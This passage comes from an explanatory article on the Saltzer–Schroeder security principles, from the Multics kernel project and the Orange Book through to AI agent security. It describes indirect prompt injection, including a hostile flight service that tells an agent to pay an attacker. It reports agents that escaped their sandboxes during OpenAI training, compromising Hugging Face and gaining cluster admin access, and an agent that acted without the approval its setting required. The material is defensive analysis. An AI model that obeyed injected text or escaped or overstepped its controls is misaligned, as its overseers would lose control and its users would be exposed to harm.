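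The team also had to remove circular dependencies from the remaining code, which prevented an auditor from checking modules one at a time. When a program needed data from disk, the memory manager called the process manager to run another program in the meantime. But the process manager kept its records of idle processes in memory that the memory manager controlled. The new design split the process manager in two. The lower part ran a fixed number of processes and kept their records permanently in main memory, so the memory manager could safely depend on it. The upper part used the memory manager to store the records of any number of additional processes.

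Some rules that were simple for users required complicated code. Multics let people open any file whose access control list named them, even if they could not read the directories above it. Names can reveal information, so Multics also had to hide from everyone else whether those directories existed. The supervisor had done this by following the whole path internally and reporting only whether it had found the file.

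Bratt, a master's student, moved most of that work out of the kernel. The part that remained returned an identifier for any name a user looked up in a hidden directory, whether or not the name existed, so the user learned nothing until he tried to open the file. Schroeder and colleagues called this an "elegant, if unsatisfying, gimmick". The alternative was to change access rules that had emerged from years of experiments and kept users' mistakes to a minimum, so economy of mechanism conflicted with psychological acceptability.

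### Half the code

The project started with 54,000 lines of source code that an auditor would have had to read, and perhaps a hundred or more programmers had worked on it. About 44,000 lines were in ring 0 and 10,000 in the programs that handled logins and accounting. The team identified possible cuts of 28,000 lines:

| Change | Lines cut | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the dynamic linker | 2,000 | trial implementation |
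| Remove part of the name manager | 1,000 | trial implementation |
| Remove most of the login and accounting programs | 9,000 | trial implementation |
| Remove most of the network code | 6,000 | estimate, project nearly finished |
| Simplify system start-up | 2,000 | estimate |
| Rewrite assembly language in PL/I | 8,000 | estimate, with a trial on the memory manager |
| **Total** | **28,000** | |

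The proposed cuts would have left 26,000 lines of code. Trials directly supported the first three cuts, which totaled 12,000 lines. The rewritten memory manager was only about 1,000 lines shorter, so most of the 8,000-line reduction expected from using PL/I was extrapolated.

The dynamic linker found the segments that a running program referred to by name. It made up about 4% of the code, but moving it out of the kernel eliminated 11% of the entry points through which users could call the kernel. The linker served users' programs and had little to do with protection, so an unusually large share of its entry points were open to those programs. It also had to process data that users controlled and could deliberately make inconsistent. Once the linker was outside the kernel, a malfunction in it could no longer undermine protection for everyone, and users could replace it with their own.

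The trials suggested that these changes would not slow Multics much. The linker ran somewhat slower outside the kernel, for reasons the team thought it could fix, and the name manager ran somewhat faster. The new login programs were about 3% slower. The memory manager slowed the most. Even after tuning, its PL/I version used 50% more processor time than the assembly language version. The team expected this to matter only on machines short of memory.

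Multics with the mandatory controls performed no differently in daily use, and Schroeder and colleagues concluded that "a secure system need have no performance penalty". That conclusion went beyond their evidence, since they had not finished the trial of the two-part process manager and called their prediction for it speculative.

The team was disappointed with the reduction in size. In 1973 Saltzer had hoped for a tenfold cut, which would have left about 5,000 lines. Redesigning the memory manager had removed many of the paths between pieces of code, but most of the pieces were still necessary. The team believed that removing these paths made the kernel considerably easier to understand, although it had no good way to measure the improvement. Meanwhile, the compiled code in ring 0 of the standard system grew by 48% between 1974 and June 1977 as Honeywell and others added features.

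The Air Force suspended the project in October 1976, according to Schroeder and colleagues. Karger and Schell say the order to stop came in August, when Air Force Systems Command ended its computer security work. They considered the project successful and cheap by military standards. MIT completed its report in June 1977, but nobody rebuilt Multics around the new kernel or carried out the planned audit.

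### A kernel for secrecy rules alone

Schell and researchers at MITRE had favoured a smaller kernel that enforced only the mandatory rules. Software outside the kernel would apply the access control lists, and auditors would not have to certify it. An error in that software could give a user the private file of a colleague with the same clearance and compartments, but not a file above his clearance.

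The military might accept that risk, since its main concern was the leak of classified information. The loss would be much greater at a university or commercial computer utility, where users may have no clearances and rely on access control lists for protection from each other. MIT's kernel covered both clearances and access control lists, but it had more code than auditors could verify with the methods of the time.

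Leaving out access control lists would also have saved relatively little code. Douglas Wells, who wrote the detailed size study in the final report, began with a broader count of the 1977 system, about 101,600 lines. He estimated that simplifications could reduce this to about 44,500 lines with access control lists still in the kernel, and to 38,000 without them. Most of the code provided files, memory and processes, and would be needed whatever the rules for using them. Schroeder had expected this in 1975. Wells regarded 38,000 lines as an upper limit, and projects to build kernels for the simpler UNIX system suggested a lower limit of about 4,000.

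In 2009, researchers completed a computer-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel met its specification. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes it as the first kernel verified in this way. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, seL4 then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, and the 200,000-line proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. Unlike the proposed Multics kernel, seL4 leaves files and directories to programs outside it.

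## The principles in later standards, textbooks and AI agents

### The Orange Book

In 1977, a year after the Air Force suspended the Multics kernel project, the US Department of Defense began a programme to encourage manufacturers to build secure computers. Its Computer Security Center opened in 1981 and drew on work by MITRE to write criteria for judging such computers. The centre published them in August 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, and the Department of Defense (1985) adopted a revised version as a standard. Roger Schell, who had broken into Multics with Paul Karger, is listed in its acknowledgements as one of the original architects.

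The Orange Book sorted systems into four divisions. Division D was for systems that failed to qualify for a higher division. In division C, owners decided who could use their information, and the system recorded what users did. Division B added mandatory secrecy rules of the kind MIT had adopted for the Multics kernel, and division A required a verified design.

Richard Smith (2012), who wrote a security textbook, found that most of the 1975 principles appeared in the Orange Book. Complete mediation is easy to recognise in the requirement to check each access according to who is asking, though Smith did not match the principles to requirements one by one. The Orange Book also required systems to keep a log of security-related events and protect it from alteration, which is a form of the compromise recording that Saltzer and Schroeder had doubted.

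In division C and the lower part of division B, evaluators relied mostly on testing, which Saltzer and Schroeder had considered weak evidence. For the higher classes, evaluators analysed the design with increasing rigour.

### Which principles lasted

In 1991, the US National Research Council recommended drafting a standard set of security principles. Smith's *Security Design Principles*, a longer version of his 2012 article, describes several attempts to do so. In 1992, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published a list of principles that included ethics and democracy. In 1995, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised that security should be cost-effective. This guidance was for managers and was of little use to designers.

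In 2001 a NIST team wrote a more technical list of 33 principles, some too specific to apply everywhere. One of these was to isolate systems open to the public from those critical to an organisation's mission, which a company that depends on internet sales cannot do.

Smith also reviewed 12 textbooks from the previous ten years while looking for one to teach from. Few gave a list of principles, but almost all included least privilege, usually under that name. He judged that least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism still thrived. Least common mechanism had survived mainly because computers had become cheap enough that people who distrusted each other no longer had to share one.

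Smith thought that designers had neglected or abandoned the other three:

- **Economy of mechanism.** Companies sell new versions of their products by adding features, and each addition makes the product more complex. Much free software develops in the same way.
- **Complete mediation.** Networks divide security decisions among firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products. A filter that examines individual packets of data cannot recognise a virus in an email, so no single device can make the whole decision.
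- **Psychological acceptability.** Designers praise ease of use, but cost often takes priority. Users have merely resigned themselves to passwords, and predicting the effect of a change to a file's permissions still takes a sophisticated understanding of the existing ones.

The argument about complete mediation is the weakest of these, because the 1975 principle does not require one device to make all the checks. Several filters could satisfy it together if nothing could bypass them. Smith's point about simplicity is harder to dispute, and Multics itself had kept growing while MIT was trying to shrink it.

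Saltzer and Schroeder had thought that two ideas, work factor and compromise recording, applied only imperfectly to computers. By 2012 both were standard practice. Designers used work factor to choose the length of passwords and encryption keys, and every secure system kept logs. Smith conceded that the effort of guessing a key is hard to compare with the effort of finding a vulnerable server, which is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's original objection to work factor.

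Saltzer had revised the list by then. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, gave 16 general principles and others for particular subjects, including six for security. The table compares the 1975 ideas with Smith's description of the 2009 book and with Smith's own verdicts.

| 1975 idea | Saltzer and Kaashoek | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | kept | neglected |
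| Fail-safe defaults | kept | thriving, often as "deny by default" |
| Complete mediation | kept | neglected |
| Open design | kept, as a general principle | thriving |
| Separation of privilege | not among those kept | thriving, sometimes as "segregation of duties" |
| Least privilege | kept | thriving |
| Least common mechanism | kept | thriving |
| Psychological acceptability | reworded as "least astonishment" | neglected |
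| Work factor | left out | standard practice |
| Compromise recording | left out | standard practice |

Saltzer's and Smith's views on simplicity could differ without contradiction because Saltzer was recommending what designers should do, while Smith was reporting what they did. Saltzer and Kaashoek also added "adopt sweeping simplifications", which Smith read as an admission of how complex systems had become, and "design for iteration", which means improving a design repeatedly.

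They also advised designers to minimise secrets, "because they probably won't remain secret for long". In support, Smith cited a fighter jet project of the late 1990s that needed dozens of encryption keys. Managing them separately became very difficult.

In the 2009 wording, complete mediation means checking every requested action for "authenticity, integrity, and authorization". A system must therefore check that a request is genuine, that it is unaltered, and that the person making it has permission. AI agents make the first two checks difficult.

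### Agents with their users' permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. For example, an agent asked to find an event in recent emails and save a summary searches the mailbox, reads the results and writes a file. The model receives the user's request and the retrieved emails as one stream of text. If a stranger's email contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though it came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

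An ordinary access check may not stop the resulting action, because the agent usually has its user's permissions. If the user is allowed to read a private file and send email, the agent is too, even when someone else wrote the instruction to send the file. Multics users faced a similar risk from borrowed programs, which compartments and the outer rings were meant to confine. But a borrowed program's instructions were normally fixed before it ran, whereas an agent takes in new ones as it works.

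Multics could also mark a segment as data so that the processor would refuse to execute it. Language models have no dependable equivalent. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), developers have trained models to ignore instructions in text marked as data, but persistent attackers keep finding ways around this training. An agent sometimes needs to follow instructions it finds, such as those in a tool's documentation, and false information can mislead it even when it ignores every instruction. The paper therefore recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing security rules in the software around it.

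It examines 11 real attacks on agents and identifies the principles each one violated. Many violated more than one.

| Principle | Attacks, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Protecting the trusted parts from tampering | 2 |
| Allowing for human error | 2 |

These are selected cases, so the counts do not measure how often agents fail in each way. The counts also depend on judgement. The paper's discussion attributes a seventh case to excessive privilege, but its table does not count that case under least privilege.

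Secure information flow, the principle violated in every case, limits what a program may do with information after reading it. It is not one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles from 1975. The MITRE model adopted for the Multics kernel had such a rule, which access control lists alone could not enforce.

Such a rule is difficult to apply to a language model. A system would normally label each piece of data and copy the labels to whatever a program produces from it. But a model mixes all its inputs, so the only safe assumption is that its output needs all their labels. Everything soon has every label, which makes the labels useless.

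### AgentSandbox

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, drew on the 1975 paper to design AgentSandbox. AgentSandbox applies least privilege, complete mediation and psychological acceptability, along with the later principle of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection in case one fails.

In AgentSandbox, a persistent agent keeps the user's personal details and never deals directly with outside services. The system creates a temporary agent for each task and deletes it afterwards. A "data minimizer" passes the temporary agent only the details it needs, a firewall checks everything the agent exchanges with outside services, and a filter examines its results before the persistent agent receives them.

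Suppose a user asks for help planning a trip to Paris and an attacker controls the flight search service. The service returns a note telling the agent to pay the attacker $500. The firewall should reject the note because it does not fit the expected format for flight results. If the attacker asks for the user's social security number instead, the temporary agent cannot reveal it because the data minimizer never supplied it.

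AgentSandbox adjusts its own data-sharing policies so that users don't have to write rules. It uses a score that balances privacy against success at the task. The firewall's rules stay fixed to guard against mistakes in the learned policies.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are averages across the four areas:

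| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 85.7% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| Allow only tools that seem necessary | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Stop when a detector suspects an injection | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

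AgentSandbox had the lowest average rate of successful attacks and completed almost as many tasks as the undefended agent when there was no attack. The article gives 58.84% as the undefended agent's average rate of successful attacks, but that figure is the share of tasks completed under attack. It also wrongly states that AgentSandbox had the lowest rate in every area, although the detector stopped every attack in banking and travel.

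The comparison used only one style of attack, an instruction to do something else before the agent's original task. The results are therefore little evidence of how well AgentSandbox would resist an attacker who studies it and adapts.

### Unchanged principles

AI companies, government institutes and academics met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss AI safety. Their work produced ten principles for managing agents. Under the first, least privilege, an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires, those permissions should change with the task, and any increase should need explicit authorisation. Chinese and Singaporean agencies have given similar advice, though it is not yet binding.

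Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, presents a design as "the application of unchanged principles to this changed setting". The design applies complete mediation through checks at seven points, from the agent's first plan to the final record of what it did. Under fail-safe defaults, an action goes ahead only if every relevant part of the system approves it. Compromise recording, one of the two ideas Saltzer and Schroeder had doubts about in 1975, is central to the design.

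For least privilege, Tallam limits what one agent can pass on to another. Suppose that a user delegates a task to a planning agent, which delegates part of it to a second agent:

- The user may read email, send email and delete files.
- The planning agent may read and send email.
- The second agent's own permissions cover reading email and deleting files.

The second agent can use only the permissions granted at every step, so it can only read email. This prevents it from exceeding the authority of whoever delegated the task. But someone still has to decide which permissions the planning agent needs.

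The principles have also changed more than Tallam's word "unchanged" suggests. In 1975, separation of privilege meant requiring two keys. Tallam uses the term for rules that stop an agent from combining permissions dangerously, for example by sending messages outside the company after reading confidential material. This use is closer to the MITRE model. The published tests cover the core of the software that applies the rules, but not how it performs with working agents.

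*AgentKernel* (2026) also bases its design on least privilege, fail-safe defaults, economy of mechanism and complete mediation, and claims only that applying them to agents is new. It stresses that an agent must have no way to reach tools or data without going through the checks, because mediation would otherwise be incomplete.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 showed how easily designers can miss such a route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that OpenAI ran agents in separate, restricted environments during internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The agents communicated with each other and reached the internet through a shared service for obtaining software packages. Without direction from any outsider, they compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

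The paper attributes this to failures of complete mediation, information flow and least privilege. The shared package service is also the kind of channel that the principle of least common mechanism is meant to minimize. The paper considers the objection that capable agents will always escape such controls, and replies that the incident exposed an incomplete implementation, not a flaw in the principles. That is plausible here, but the same could be said after any escape. Designers need to know beforehand whether they have closed every route, and they cannot determine that from the principles alone.

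### Permissions for an unknown task

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues studied the same 11 attacks and found least privilege hard to apply to agents. A phone app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can work out in advance which permissions it needs. A user may ask an agent to do almost anything, so nobody knows which permissions it needs until the user makes a request.

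In their example, a user tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a website where programmers manage software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no access to anything else on the site. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The system could erase everything the agent has read, which is safe but loses useful information. Otherwise it has to choose the new permissions while the agent's memory may contain an attacker's text.

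Another language model could choose them, but it might also make mistakes or be misled by the attacker's text. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time, attackers can look for the remaining 1%. They call for policy languages that let software work out how a new rule changes an agent's overall authority.

Detailed rules are more practical when an agent has a few well-defined tools. For example, a system can restrict a "send email" tool to certain addresses. Christodorescu and colleagues cite Progent, a language for writing such rules. In one evaluation, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 41.2% to 2.2% while the agents remained useful.

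An agent that operates a whole computer, browser or phone may act through clicks and keystrokes. The same click can open a news article or approve a payment, so a rule about clicks does little to limit what the agent can do. One proposal, ceLLMate, controls a browser agent by checking the messages the browser sends to websites, because those messages show more clearly what a click will do. It depends on information from the websites' developers, and someone still has to turn each user's request into rules for those messages.

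The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much work remains after designers accept the principles. Tallam's design can prevent an agent from exceeding its permissions, but the GitLab example shows that choosing the right permissions is a separate and largely unsolved problem.

### Asking the user

An agent can ask its user for permission whenever it is unsure. Coding agents often do this, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's Codex, for example, ran commands in a restricted environment with no network access and asked the user before running one outside it. Kim and colleagues wanted these requests to explain an action's likely effects, so that users could make informed decisions and avoid fatigue.

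In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed systems for setting users' permissions with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the 21 had all three qualities they looked for: little effort for users, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval constantly or to let an AI model decide, with little explanation or control. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research showing that people overwhelmed by permission requests often grant too much. The principle of psychological acceptability was meant to address this danger.

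Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted controls to match users' idea of what they were protecting. Michael and Roesner found that Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes did not meet this standard. With the "Needs approval" setting on, it created an email draft without asking because it had inferred permission from the user's request. Users could not turn off this behaviour without blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser.

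Michael and Roesner explored these products themselves in May and June 2026 and did not study users. They could not inspect the companies' software, and the products may have changed since. Their findings still show how the settings could mislead a careful user.

Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. The commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder during a session, and the agent still had that access if the user returned to the session later.
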